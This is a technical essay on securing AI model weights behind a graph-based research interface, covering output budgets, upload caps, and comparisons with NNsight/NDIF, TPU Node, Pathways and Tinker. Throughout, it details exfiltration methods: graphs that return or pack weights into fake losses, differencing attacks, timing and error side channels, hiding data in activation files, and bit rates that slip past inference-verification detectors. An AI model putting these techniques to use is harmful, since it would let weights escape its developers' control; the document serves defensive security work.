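
The one-hot trick from the first section needs sixteen requests to read out W. An attacker can do it in one by replacing the last line of `mean_loss` with `return W`, so that the graph ends like this:

```mlir
  return %W : tensor<512x1000xf32>
```

This identity graph outputs one of its inputs unchanged. Its operations are all on the allowlist, its shapes are correct, and the compiler translates it faithfully. The executor returns the whole matrix, which is 2,048,000 bytes.

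### Why banning that output isn't enough

The checker could refuse to return any stored weight tensor, but the attacker would then return `2 * W` and halve the numbers on the front end. Limiting each request to a single number would slow the attacker down, but that number can still carry weights:

```python
def fake_loss(W, i):
    q = jnp.round((W.ravel() + 1) * 127.5)
    return (q[i] + 256 * q[i+1] + 65536 * q[i+2]) / 2**22
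```

If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the first line turns each of them into a whole number from 0 to 255. The second line packs three of these numbers into one value. A 32-bit float can hold every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, so the packing preserves all three. The final division gives a result between 0 and 4 that looks like an ordinary loss. The attacker gets an 8-bit copy of all 512,000 weights in 170,667 requests.

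The executor could track which outputs depend on the weights. It would mark W, then mark every result calculated from something already marked. In the original `mean_loss` graph, this marks nine of the eleven operations, leaving only the two constants. The real loss and the fake one get the same mark. Tracking shows whether an output depends on the weights but not how much it reveals about them, and almost every useful result from an experiment on a model depends on its weights.

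Tracking which outputs depend on the weights is still useful, because outputs that don't, such as the current learning rate, can be returned without restriction. The tracking has to cover control flow as well as arithmetic. If a weight determines how many times a `while` loop runs, a counter inside the loop reveals information about the weight even though no operation copies it. Tensors stored behind handles also have to stay marked as dependent on the weights, or a later request could return them without restriction.

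### The output budget

The executor can't distinguish legitimate results from ones that leak the weights, so it has to rely on the output budget, which works whatever the graph calculates. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, treat the weights as a string of random bits that the attacker has to reconstruct. If the string has n bits and the attacker receives b bits of results, the chance of reconstructing all of it is at most 2^(b−n). Real weights aren't random, which helps the attacker, but b bits of output can't carry more than b bits of information, no matter which operations produced them.

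A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. An experiment that returns one 4-byte loss every 10 seconds sends out about 35 kB a day, and at that rate it would take about 79,000 years to send out 1 TB. An experiment that returns one million activation vectors, each with 10,000 two-byte values, sends out 20 GB, so fifty such experiments would send out as much data as the whole model contains.

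These figures assume that the attacker needs every byte, but an attacker can compress the weights first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how far an attacker can compress the weights if they repair the model afterwards with extra training. They reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining on one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, the model scored 54.9% on a standard exam-style test, compared with 56.5% before compression.

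They also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might still work when compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test the compressed model. A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse than the small one. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they retrained it on far less data. The 0.1-bit figure is best treated as a pessimistic planning assumption.

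| Results leaving each day | Full copy (1 TB) | At 1.15 bits per parameter (144 GB) | At 0.1 bits per parameter (12.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss every 10 seconds (35 kB) | 79,000 years | 11,400 years | 990 years |
| 1,000 activation vectors (20 MB) | 137 years | 20 years | 21 months |
| One million activation vectors (20 GB) | 50 days | 7 days | 15 hours |

Compression therefore makes little practical difference to an experiment that returns only losses, but it could let someone steal the model within a week if they can return activations without restriction.

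Brown and colleagues give a general formula for the time in days:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the output each user receives per day, N is the number of users the attacker controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry stolen data. An attacker who has taken over a chat service must hide the weights in ordinary answers, so s is assumed to be at most 0.1. With a graph interface, s can be close to 1 because the attacker designs the result.

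By one estimate, stealing the weights of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model through a text service with 200,000 fake accounts would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with a compression factor of 32. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the attack each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from about 0.2% to 83%.

#### When part of the model is enough

Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. This is reasonable for a thief who wants to run the model, but some small parts are valuable. If the laboratory built its model by fine-tuning a public one, the attacker needs only the difference between the two sets of weights. Interpretability researchers sometimes find a single direction in a model's activations that strongly affects its behaviour. In the example, such a direction takes up 20 kB, and an attacker could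 send it out as fake losses in less than a day, so no budget that allows useful research will protect secrets this small.

A laboratory can regularly transform the weights to try to make pieces stolen at different times hard to combine. These transformations leave the model's behaviour unchanged. For example, the laboratory can rotate two attention matrices so that the rotations cancel out. But the product of the matrices stays the same, and Brown and colleagues describe how an attacker can use it to undo much of the transformation. A hostile graph could compute this product and return it. Brown and colleagues had more success with a hidden watermark that identifies where and when someone stole a copy. The watermark survived fine-tuning, but they didn't test it against deliberate removal, and it helps only after the theft.

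### A cap outside the executor

The SL5 draft's hardware limit would still hold if a hostile graph took over the executor. Thiergart and colleagues describe the limit as a hard cap that works even when nobody detects a theft. Larger transfers have to go out on encrypted physical media.

The draft relies on an output cap only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the laboratory needs other controls. The laboratory should set the cap according to the size of the model and the attackers it expects, but the draft gives no numbers and lists the thresholds as an open question.

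The example shows why an export limit is hard to choose. If the laboratory wants even a 12.5 GB copy to take two years to export, all its researchers together can export about 17 MB a day, or roughly 200 bytes a second. That is plenty for losses, but it allows only about 850 activation vectors a day. If the laboratory doubts that compression below 1.15 bits per parameter would work, it can allow almost 200 MB a day. How much researchers can export therefore depends heavily on how far the weights can be compressed, which is still unsettled.

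The idea is older than the draft. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from February 2024, argues that the text a laboratory's best model generates over its lifetime may not be much larger than the model. The post gives about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop all theft short of a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful extra defence. It proposes using cables that physically can't carry more than the permitted rate and having several independent devices count the traffic.

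The more than 100 security controls in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* include preliminary limits of this kind around the environments that hold the company's model weights. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy.

A hardware cap can't distinguish between projects, so one careless experiment could use up everyone's allowance. The laboratory therefore also needs the executor's budget, set well below the cap. Data going into the enclave doesn't count against either limit, so researchers can send in large datasets.

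### Attacks that combine permitted requests

Thiergart and colleagues warn that current accelerators have no mechanism to stop composition attacks. In the draft, an attacker must control the host computer to rearrange approved operations. A graph interface is designed for combining operations, so an attacker can do it openly.

Several requests can together reveal what a limit on each request is meant to hide. Suppose the executor returns activations only as averages over at least 1,000 texts. An attacker asks for the average over 1,001 texts, then for the average over all but one of them. Both requests are allowed, but multiplying the first average by 1,001 and the second by 1,000, then subtracting, gives the activations for the missing text, apart from small rounding errors.

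The draft's remedies, approved sequences and verified fused kernels, would keep researchers from inventing their own sequences. An output budget would still allow this. It counts both averages, and the attacker can't learn more from them than they contain together. But the budget has to cover everyone who might be cooperating, since the two requests could come from different accounts.

### Smaller and simpler results

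The executor can limit results to a short list of types, such as a mean loss, an accuracy, a histogram with 20 bars or the five most likely next tokens, and calculate them with its own code. This stops a graph from returning an arbitrary number labelled as a loss. But the attacker still chooses the inputs and the "correct" answers, and can pick ones that make a genuine loss depend mostly on a few weights. Fixed types mainly keep results small and make odd requests easier to notice. They also give researchers less flexibility, because nobody can use a new kind of measurement until someone adds it.

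A very small result can still be useful. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) let a small model, Claude Haiku, ask a larger one, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about a problem. Depending on the test set, Haiku then solved 7% to 72% of the problems that it had previously got wrong and a stronger model had got right. Much of the gain came from Haiku reconsidering its work. When it answered its own questions instead of asking Opus, it did nearly as well on most of the eight test sets and slightly better on two.

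Some experiments return text, which takes up less of the budget if the executor compresses it. Redwood Research suggests putting a weaker model, one the laboratory could accept losing, on both sides of the boundary, so that words this model predicts well need very few bits. It guesses that this might shrink text by a factor of 100. In tests, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues reduced text to about 3% of its original size, a factor of about 33, by having the model rewrite its answer more briefly before compressing it. A researcher studying the exact wording couldn't use the rewritten version.

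Rounding reduces the information in each number. A loss between 0 and 9.999, rounded to three decimal places, has 10,000 possible values, which is about 13 bits instead of 32. An attacker then needs about 2.4 times as many requests to get the same amount of information, so rounding alone won't stop an attacker willing to send more requests. The executor must do the rounding after the graph finishes. Rounding also affects researchers, since someone comparing two optimizers may no longer see a difference of 0.0003. Adding random noise has a similar effect, but an attacker can average it away by repeating the request.

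### Accounting by project

The executor should count each result toward a project's total and keep that total for as long as the weights remain valuable. Counting by account would let an attacker extract more by opening more accounts. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reader calculated that leaking a 0.64 TB model at 128 bytes per user session would take 550 months with 10 million sessions a month, but only five and a half months with a billion.

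The laboratory needs a limit on total exports as well as a budget for each project. If 200 projects can each export 100 MB a month, an attacker with access to all of them could take 20 GB a month and have the 144 GB copy in about seven months. A new checkpoint of the same model shouldn't reset the count, because most of what an attacker learned about the old weights probably still applies.

Accounting requires an honest researcher to do some planning. They might use up a month's allowance on activations from the wrong layer and have to ask for more. The front end can help by showing how much of the allowance a request will use before sending it, which is easy when the output shapes are fixed.

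### Keeping large tensors inside

Most experiments that produce large tensors don't need to export them. The executor can store a million activation vectors and return only a handle, which the researcher uses in a second graph that analyses them. That graph might train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. The probe has about 10,000 weights and takes up 20 kB, a millionth of the size of the activations, and the researcher may need only its accuracy.

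Thiergart and colleagues recommend the same approach for whole systems. Programs that need a lot of data can run inside the enclave, which can remove a model's intermediate reasoning or combine results before sending anything out. If a model generates many answers and a program picks the best, only that answer has to leave the enclave. Redwood Research also suggests a middle zone next to the data centre, where approved researchers could receive more data than is allowed to leave the site.

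This greatly reduces output, but the researcher has to know what to calculate. Someone who normally scrolls through activations looking for anything strange must instead write a graph that finds strange cases and returns a few. Stored tensors also take up space, so the executor needs expiry dates and storage limits.

### Releasing a large result by hand

Sometimes a researcher needs to export gigabytes of data. The laboratory can allow this after a review, preferably by two people, but the reviewers can't learn much from inspecting the file. For example, a file of one million activation vectors contains ten billion numbers. An attacker could replace the last bit of each number with stolen data, hiding 1.25 GB in a file that looked normal and still worked for most analyses. Ten such files could hold the most compressed copy of the example model.

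The reviewers should examine the graph instead, since it has to contain the operations that hide the data. They can realistically do this for a short graph that runs the model and returns one layer's output. For a complicated graph, the researcher could ask for a simpler version that only collects the activations, then do the rest of the analysis outside. A review may take hours or days, so it makes more sense for a dataset that a team will use for months than for a quick look at an idea.

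### Timing, errors and logs

A graph can also send out information through its running time, without putting it in a result. Suppose a weight determines how many rounds of a loop the graph runs, from 0 to 255, and each round takes a millisecond. If the front end can measure the delay accurately, it receives one byte per request. In the example with a loss every 10 seconds, this increases the bytes that leave each day by a quarter, and the budget doesn't include the extra bytes.

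The executor can hide most of what a job's running time reveals by delaying each result until the time elapsed, in seconds, reaches the next power of two. There are only 18 such times between one second and 36 hours, so each return time reveals at most about four bits. The researcher waits up to twice as long. The executor could instead fix the return time before the job starts, which reveals even less but makes short jobs slow.

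Errors can also reveal information about the weights. A graph could deliberately exceed its memory or time limit only when a certain weight is positive, so even a "failed" message reveals one bit. Once the weights are attached, the executor should return the same code for every failure, count each one against the budget, and keep the details for its own staff. This makes debugging harder, because a researcher won't know whether a job ran out of memory or time.

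Logs and dashboards can also leak information about the weights, which is easy to overlook. If researchers can see a chart of how busy the chips are, a graph could leak one bit a second, or 10.8 kB a day, by alternating between heavy and light work. Crash dumps are far worse because they may contain the weights themselves. The laboratory should keep detailed monitoring data inside the enclave and publish only coarse figures, such as hourly averages.

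### Detecting a leak in a model's answers

Recent research on detecting weight theft deals mostly with ordinary text services. The attacker has taken over the server that runs the model and hides data in the model's choice of words. The defender reruns some of the requests on a trusted machine with the same random seed and checks whether it produces the same tokens.

The check isn't exact, because small numerical differences sometimes change a token on an honest server. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) found that this affects about 2% of tokens. If each of those tokens has two plausible values, an attacker can hide about 0.02 bits per token without being detected, although specially written prompts might allow more. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, their detector reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the original, with a false-positive rate below 1%. In their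 example, stealing a 1 TB model takes more than 200 days instead of about one.

They left open how to combine evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the obvious rule of raising an alarm at the first token the detector classifies as dangerous. On three of the four models, this rule raised a false alarm in every honest run, and on all four it missed an attacker who didn't know the random seed.

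Their own monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that numerical noise rarely causes, and 0 otherwise. q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ is a weight that the monitor sets from earlier answers. On honest traffic the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The full monitor averages seven such scores. Allowing for errors in estimating q brings the total false-alarm risk to 1%. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and the serving software resemble those used for calibration.

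| Attack | Model | Bits hidden per token | Runs detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker doesn't know the seed | All four models | 0.10 to 0.18 | 100%, typically after 6 to 14 answers |
| Attacker knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100%, typically after 85 answers |
| Attacker knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 5.6% |
| Attacker knows the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

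The last model produces more mismatches in honest use, which makes an attack harder to detect. Its 250 answers contain about 70,000 tokens, so the undetected attack could carry roughly 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that their method can slow the theft of a whole model but doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets.

Rerunning a request on a trusted machine wouldn't expose a hostile graph, because the graph itself specifies the leak and the rerun would return the same stolen weights. Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 scheme excludes cases like this, where a model's intended behaviour reveals its weights. It also assumes that the attacker has no side channels such as timing.

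Rerunning a graph and comparing the results could still reveal that an attacker has taken over the executor and is returning false results. Rounding would help because it removes most of the small numerical differences between uncompromised runs, which leaves less room to hide data. An attacker could still send a few bytes before being detected, so the laboratory should keep encryption keys and passwords out of the executor.

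## Which research work fits: evidence from services that accept graphs or fixed requests

Limits on operations and outputs are worth having only if researchers can still do their work. There seems to be no public account of a laboratory running its research through an interface like this, but four services have kept users' programs off the machines that hold the model, at least for a time. Although none was built to hide weights from a hostile state, they are good evidence of what users miss under such restrictions, because three of them later let users run their own code beside the accelerators. The fourth accepts only a short list of calls.

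### NNsight's intervention graph

NNsight is an open-source Python library for examining and changing what happens inside a model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, runs NNsight experiments on large public models so researchers without a GPU cluster can study them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the original system, which was built around a graph that closely resembles the one proposed here.

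One of their examples sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which makes the model say "lie" where it would have said "truth". In slightly shortened form:

```python
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

In the 2024 design, this code ran as follows:

1. Python went through the block without running the model. NNsight recorded each operation, and it could use PyTorch's fake tensors to check shapes and types on the user's machine.
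2. At the end of the block, NNsight had an intervention graph containing only the researcher's additions. Edges called getters brought values from the model into the graph, and edges called setters put values back into the model.
3. NNsight serialized the graph, with its getters and setters, and sent it to the server.
4. The server interleaved the graph with the model's own computation. Here it ran the model as far as layer 16, changed the three numbers and carried on.
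5. The server returned only the values that the researcher had marked with `.save()`.

The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same pass. The design supports 217 basic PyTorch operations, and users can compute gradients as well as read and replace activations.

Unlike a StableHLO graph, an intervention graph doesn't describe the model, which is already on the server. The graph therefore stays small, and the researcher needs to know only the names of the places where values can go in or out.

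The server rejected any operation outside its whitelist and gave users no direct access to the model's parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted these rules mainly so that many users could safely share one copy of a model. They contrast the server with Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, which let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model and so needed a separate copy for each user.

Blocking direct access to parameters wouldn't keep them secret, because the one-hot trick from the first section still works. With a setter for the inputs and a getter for the outputs, one request of 14,336 tokens would return the example layer's whole weight matrix, about 117 MB in 16-bit numbers. This doesn't matter for NDIF, because anyone can download the models it hosts, but a laboratory with secret weights would still need an output budget.

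#### What the graph cost in speed

Recording an experiment as a graph added almost no time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones affect the answer. NNsight, which records the experiment as a graph, took 0.335 seconds on a local machine for 32 examples on Llama-3.1-8B, and three other tools took between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds.

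Running experiments on NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay, whether the model had 125 million parameters or 66 billion. Users didn't have to wait for the weights to load. In these tests, remote execution was faster for models with at least three billion parameters.

The comparison with Petals, a service that spreads a model across volunteers' computers, is more relevant to secrecy. Petals cannot run an intervention on its servers, so it sends the activations to the user, who changes them and sends them back. Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it calculated the final measurement on the server and returned only that.

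The same choice uses less of the output budget. If the 32 examples had 15 tokens each, one layer's activations would take up about 3.9 MB, while 32 final measurements would take up 128 bytes.

### NNsight now sends Python

Current versions of NNsight let users write ordinary Python inside the block and run it alongside the model's forward pass. According to NNsight's guide for AI agents, the library extracts the code from the block, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has calculated it.

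This change lets users write an `if` that depends on a tensor's actual values and use `print` normally. But the order of the code matters more. If the code accesses layer 5 and then layer 2, the request fails or hangs, because layer 2 has already run.

In version 0.5.16, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed remote requests to carry the source code of each function instead of compiled bytecode, so that the user and the server could run different versions of Python. The same release lets users send their own modules with a request. It also lets them run one part of an experiment on their own machine while the server pauses, which is as convenient as a host callback but safer.

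The server's protection now depends on how its operator configures it. According to NDIF's page for version 0.1.3 of the server, an installation without authentication treats requests as trusted by default and runs their code in the process that holds the model. An operator can choose to run each untrusted request in a fresh process, which NDIF calls "process separation, not a security boundary", but the published server image doesn't do this by default.

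NNsight's technical documentation also includes a whitelist of Python modules for remote execution. Restricting modules is a much weaker control than restricting tensor operations, because even a short Python program can reach many objects in its process that nobody meant to expose.

NDIF's change suggests that a laboratory would face steady pressure to do the same. It doesn't show that graphs failed as a security measure, because NDIF had no secret weights to protect and was free to give users what they found convenient.

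In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), David Bau, who leads the project, proposed a more protective version of the service for closed models. It would limit outgoing bandwidth so that stealing a very large model would take all users' combined bandwidth for months or years. Bau argued that users could do the full range of legitimate work with very small downloads. This is his expectation, not a measurement, but it matches the Petals comparison.

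### From TPU Node to TPU VM

Google originally rented out its TPU chips through a setup later called TPU Node. A customer ran Python on an ordinary virtual machine, which sent TensorFlow graphs over the network to a TensorFlow server on the host machine attached to the chips. The customer couldn't log in to that host.

This caused practical problems. The host couldn't read files on the customer's machine, so training data had to be in Google's cloud storage. It couldn't run the customer's Python functions either, which ruled out some ways of preparing data. When a job failed, the most useful logs were on a machine the customer couldn't reach.

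In 2021, Google introduced TPU VMs, which give customers direct access to the host. Google presented them as simpler and easier to debug, with no need for a second machine to prepare the data. Customers could also compile and load their own operations on a TPU VM, whereas a TPU Node could run only operations that Google had built into the remote server.

TPU Node was not a strict graph interface, since TensorFlow graphs can read files and open connections. Its customers also owned the models they trained, so keeping them away from the weights had no benefit. A laboratory can solve some of the problems those customers had without giving anyone a login. For example, researchers can prepare data on the front end, though giving them full logs would risk a leak.

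### Pathways and its remote client

Google developed Pathways to let a single Python program control thousands of accelerators. The client sends compiled programs to a remote runtime, which schedules them and keeps the results in the accelerators' memory. The client refers to those results by opaque handles, which work much like weight handles. Google chose handles so that the runtime could move data around, not for secrecy.

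In a 2022 paper, Google reported that Pathways kept 2,048 TPUs almost fully busy, about as well as the usual arrangement in which every host runs its own copy of the Python program. Pathways can do this because the client sends instructions for later steps while the chips are still working on earlier ones. This is probably the best evidence that a remote front end can control very large training runs, as long as the Python code rarely has to read a computed value.

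Pathways can also run Python on the accelerator hosts, through an experimental JAX feature called colocated Python. The feature serializes a Python function and sends it to those hosts, where the function can load data or save checkpoints. Without this feature, all that data might have to pass through the single client, which would be far too slow for a large model.

A trusted executor would have to leave this option out, but it could support its two main uses through fixed services. A request to save a checkpoint needs only a weight handle and a name, and a request for data needs only a dataset name and the position of the next batch. The laboratory would write and sign the code for both services.

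### Tinker's fixed calls

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released Tinker in 2025. Customers use it to fine-tune open-weight models through a few calls, mainly to calculate gradients for a batch of data, update the weights, generate text and save the current state. The customer's Python code runs on the customer's machine and sends only data and settings, not a graph.

Tinker trains with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each matrix. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it has 262,144.

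Customers can choose from several built-in loss functions or write their own. A custom loss runs on the customer's machine even though the model is on the server:

1. The server runs the model and returns ℓᵢ, the log-probability that the model gave to each token i in the training text.
2. The customer's Python calculates the loss L from these numbers. It also calculates gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ, which measures how much the loss would change if that log-probability changed.
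3. The customer sends the values of gᵢ to the server.
4. The server runs the model again and calculates the gradient of Σ gᵢℓᵢ, treating each gᵢ as a constant.

By the chain rule, the result is exactly the gradient of L with respect to the weights. The server doesn't need to run the customer's loss function or receive its definition.

This requires an extra forward pass and an extra round trip. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the extra pass adds about a third to the arithmetic of a training step. The time per step can grow by more than a third if the chips sit idle until the customer replies.

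The trick works well because only one number per token has to pass between the customer and the server in each direction. For a training batch of two million tokens, that is about 8 MB each way. If the loss depended on one layer's activations, with 10,000 two-byte values per token, the server would have to send about 40 GB. Customers also can't inspect activations, change the model's architecture or use a new kind of optimizer.

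Tinker lets customers download the corrections they have trained, which is harmless when the base model is public. The only change a laboratory with secret weights would need to make is to give researchers a handle to those corrections instead of the corrections themselves, because training calculates them from the secret weights.

### What different kinds of research need

| Work | What stays behind handles | What returns | What researchers would ask for |
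|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Weights, optimizer state, checkpoints | Loss, gradient size, test scores | Custom kernels, Python for data and checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, LoRA corrections, optimizer state | Loss, some sample answers | Their own loss code |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights, log-probabilities, usually answers | Average reward, sometimes answers | Host callbacks for tests and tools |
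| Interpretability | Activations, gradients, probes | Averages, accuracies, selected examples | Python between layers, large downloads |
| Debugging | Faulty tensors, logs, crash dumps | Yes-or-no flags, ranges | Printing, a login on the host |
| Kernel development | Protected weights, during final tests | Timings, error sizes | Embedded kernels |

#### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training fits the output limits easily. If the executor stores 14 bytes per parameter for the weights and the optimizer's running averages, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 14 TB, which research code can reach only through handles. Each training step takes in about 16 MB for a batch of four million tokens and returns eight bytes for the loss and gradient norm. Over 500,000 steps, that output totals 4 MB.

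Speed is a bigger obstacle. A small loss of efficiency is expensive in a run that occupies thousands of chips for months, so the team will want its own kernels and way of moving data between chips. But a laboratory starts few runs of this size, so it can review and sign the code for each one. The graph interface is more useful for the many smaller experiments that come first.

Fine-tuning fits most easily. Tinker shows that people can do a lot of it with a few calls, and a graph interface would also let them change the optimizer or train only certain layers. Sample answers would probably use most of the budget, although researchers can usually judge a model from a few hundred of them.

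#### Interpretability

NNsight's first version showed that graphs can express most common interpretability methods. Researchers could no longer write Python between layers, but they could replace many conditions with a conditional operation in the graph.

Graphs could make some of this work faster. Inference software normally records the GPU operations needed to produce one token and replays the recording for each new token. A Python hook that copies out activations doesn't run during a replay, so tools that rely on such hooks turn recording off. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that turning it off raised the time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds in one test. If the measurement were part of the compiled graph, the recording could include it.

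#### Debugging and kernel development

Debugging fits worst, as experience with TPU Node suggests. A researcher whose loss has become invalid wants to stop the program and inspect its state. With a graph interface, they have to express each question as a small output of the graph. For example, a graph could return one bit per layer to show whether any of that layer's activations are invalid. For a model with 80 layers, the result is ten bytes, which the researcher can use to decide which layers to inspect next.

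This doesn't help with a faulty chip or a job that hangs before it produces any output. The laboratory would need a few trusted engineers who can read the full logs inside the enclave. Researchers would depend on them for some failures and could face frustrating delays if the engineers are busy.

Researchers can develop kernels mostly on dummy weights, so they need the graph interface only for a final test of a signed kernel on the real model.

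### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest work to fit within the boundary because it alternates between the model and outside programs. Suppose a laboratory is training a model to write code. In each step, the model receives 64 problems of 200 tokens and writes 16 answers to each. The 1,024 answers average 2,000 tokens, most of which are reasoning, and each ends with a 300-token program. A test suite then checks whether each program works.

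With a graph interface, one step could go like this:

1. The front end sends the problems, which take up about 51 kB, with the handle of the current weights. It refers by hash to a sampling graph that the executor has already compiled.
2. The executor generates all the answers in a loop inside the graph. It stores the tokens and their log-probabilities behind a handle and returns the tokens, which take up about 8.2 MB at four bytes each.
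3. The front end runs the tests in a sandbox. This needs no request to the executor.
4. The front end sends back 1,024 scores, or about 4 kB, with the handle for the answers.
5. The executor calculates the gradient, updates the weights behind their handle and returns five summary numbers, or 20 bytes.

This takes two requests, and almost all the data sent out is text. If a step takes five minutes, the laboratory completes 288 steps a day and sends out about 2.4 GB. In the earlier estimate, the limit for the whole laboratory was less than 200 MB a day to protect a 144 GB compressed copy of the weights for two years.

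The table compares this with other ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | Requests per step | Sent to the front end per step | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end chooses every token | 2,001 | 524 GB | 151 TB |
| Separate calls like Tinker's | 66 | 24.6 MB | 7.1 GB |
| Graph that returns full answers | 2 | 8.2 MB | 2.4 GB |
| Graph that returns only the programs | 2 | 1.2 MB | 354 MB |
| Tests run inside the enclave | 3 | 20 bytes | 5.8 kB |

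In the first row, an ordinary Python sampling loop fetches the model's scores for all 128,000 possible tokens every time it extends the answers. A simple translation of the Python would do this, though no laboratory would work this way. The sampling loop therefore has to be inside the graph.

The second row assumes one sampling call per problem, one gradient call and one update. The sampling calls return a token and a log-probability for each position, and the gradient call returns the log-probabilities again. A service with fixed calls can therefore return three times as many values as a graph that keeps the log-probabilities behind a handle.

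Only the last row fits within the limit. The enclave would contain a separate machine with no weights, which receives the programs, runs the tests and sends the scores directly to the executor. The front end would make one request to generate answers, one to test them and one to train. The test machine would run untrusted code, so it should have no connection except to the executor. If an attacker wrote weights into the "answers", the test machine could then send them only to the executor.

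Scoring is simpler when it doesn't need an outside program. The executor can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, or use a second model to grade it, without sending the text anywhere.

Tool use adds more requests. If each of the 1,024 answers uses a tool 30 times and they all wait for each other, the step needs about 30 rounds of generation. If they don't wait, it could need more than 30,000 separate exchanges. Most laboratories would choose not to wait, to keep the chips busy, so the tools would also have to run inside the enclave. A tool that searches the live web couldn't run there, because its search terms could carry information about the weights out of the enclave.

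### General graphs compared with fixed calls

Tinker's approach has an important security advantage. The laboratory writes all the graphs behind a fixed set of calls, so it can compile and sign them in advance. An attacker can choose only the data and a few settings, so they can't send the compiler a strange combination of operations or replace a loss with a number that contains packed weights.

| Interface | What an attacker can choose | Research it supports | What happens with a new idea |
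|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calls | Data and a few settings | Sampling, fine-tuning, standard reinforcement learning | The laboratory has to add a call, unless the client can calculate it |
| Small graphs inserted into a fixed model | Also the operations at certain points | Also most interpretability and many new losses | Usually works if there is a suitable insertion point |
| General graphs | The whole calculation | Also new architectures, optimizers and training methods | Usually works if the permitted operations can express it |

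Even a service that does a fairly narrow job through fixed calls can let an attacker run code if it reads messages unsafely. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how Meta's Llama Stack used pickle to read messages from an unauthenticated network connection, which could let a sender run code on the server. Meta replaced pickle with JSON after Oligo reported the problem. Oligo found nearly the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server.

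NNsight's original design suggests a compromise in which the laboratory compiles and signs the model itself, then lets researchers insert small graphs at named points. These graphs would mostly do simple arithmetic on activations, so an interpreter with fixed kernels could run them without much delay. The attacker's graph would never reach the main compiler. The one-hot trick would still work, though, so this design would reduce the ways to take over the executor more than it would limit what an attacker could learn from the results.

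A laboratory could offer all three interfaces and give each project the narrowest one that supports its work. Fixed calls would probably be enough for most people who train on new data or study a model's answers. Interpretability teams could use inserted graphs, and a smaller group working on architectures and optimizers could use general graphs under closer monitoring. The laboratory would have more software to maintain, but fewer accounts could attack the compiler.

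### Access for outside auditors

The same interfaces could help outside evaluators, who test a laboratory's models for dangerous behaviour. In late 2025, RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, ran three workshops on evaluators' access to models. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on 39 experts and describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators can't get the information they need. Google supported the project.

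The report distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as its activations, and white-box access includes the weights. A graph interface could offer broad grey-box access, since an auditor could measure activations, change them and calculate gradients without receiving a copy of the model.

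Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk from outside access, including model theft, manipulation of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. Read-only weight handles would prevent an auditor from changing the stored model, and an output budget would slow theft. Someone with stolen credentials could still use the auditor's output budget. The laboratory should therefore give each audit its own handles, with an expiry date.

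Auditors may not want the laboratory to see their tests, because if it knew the exact questions, it could train the model to pass them. A graph interface run by the laboratory doesn't solve this, since the executor receives the inputs and every graph. The auditor also has to trust that the executor is using the right model.

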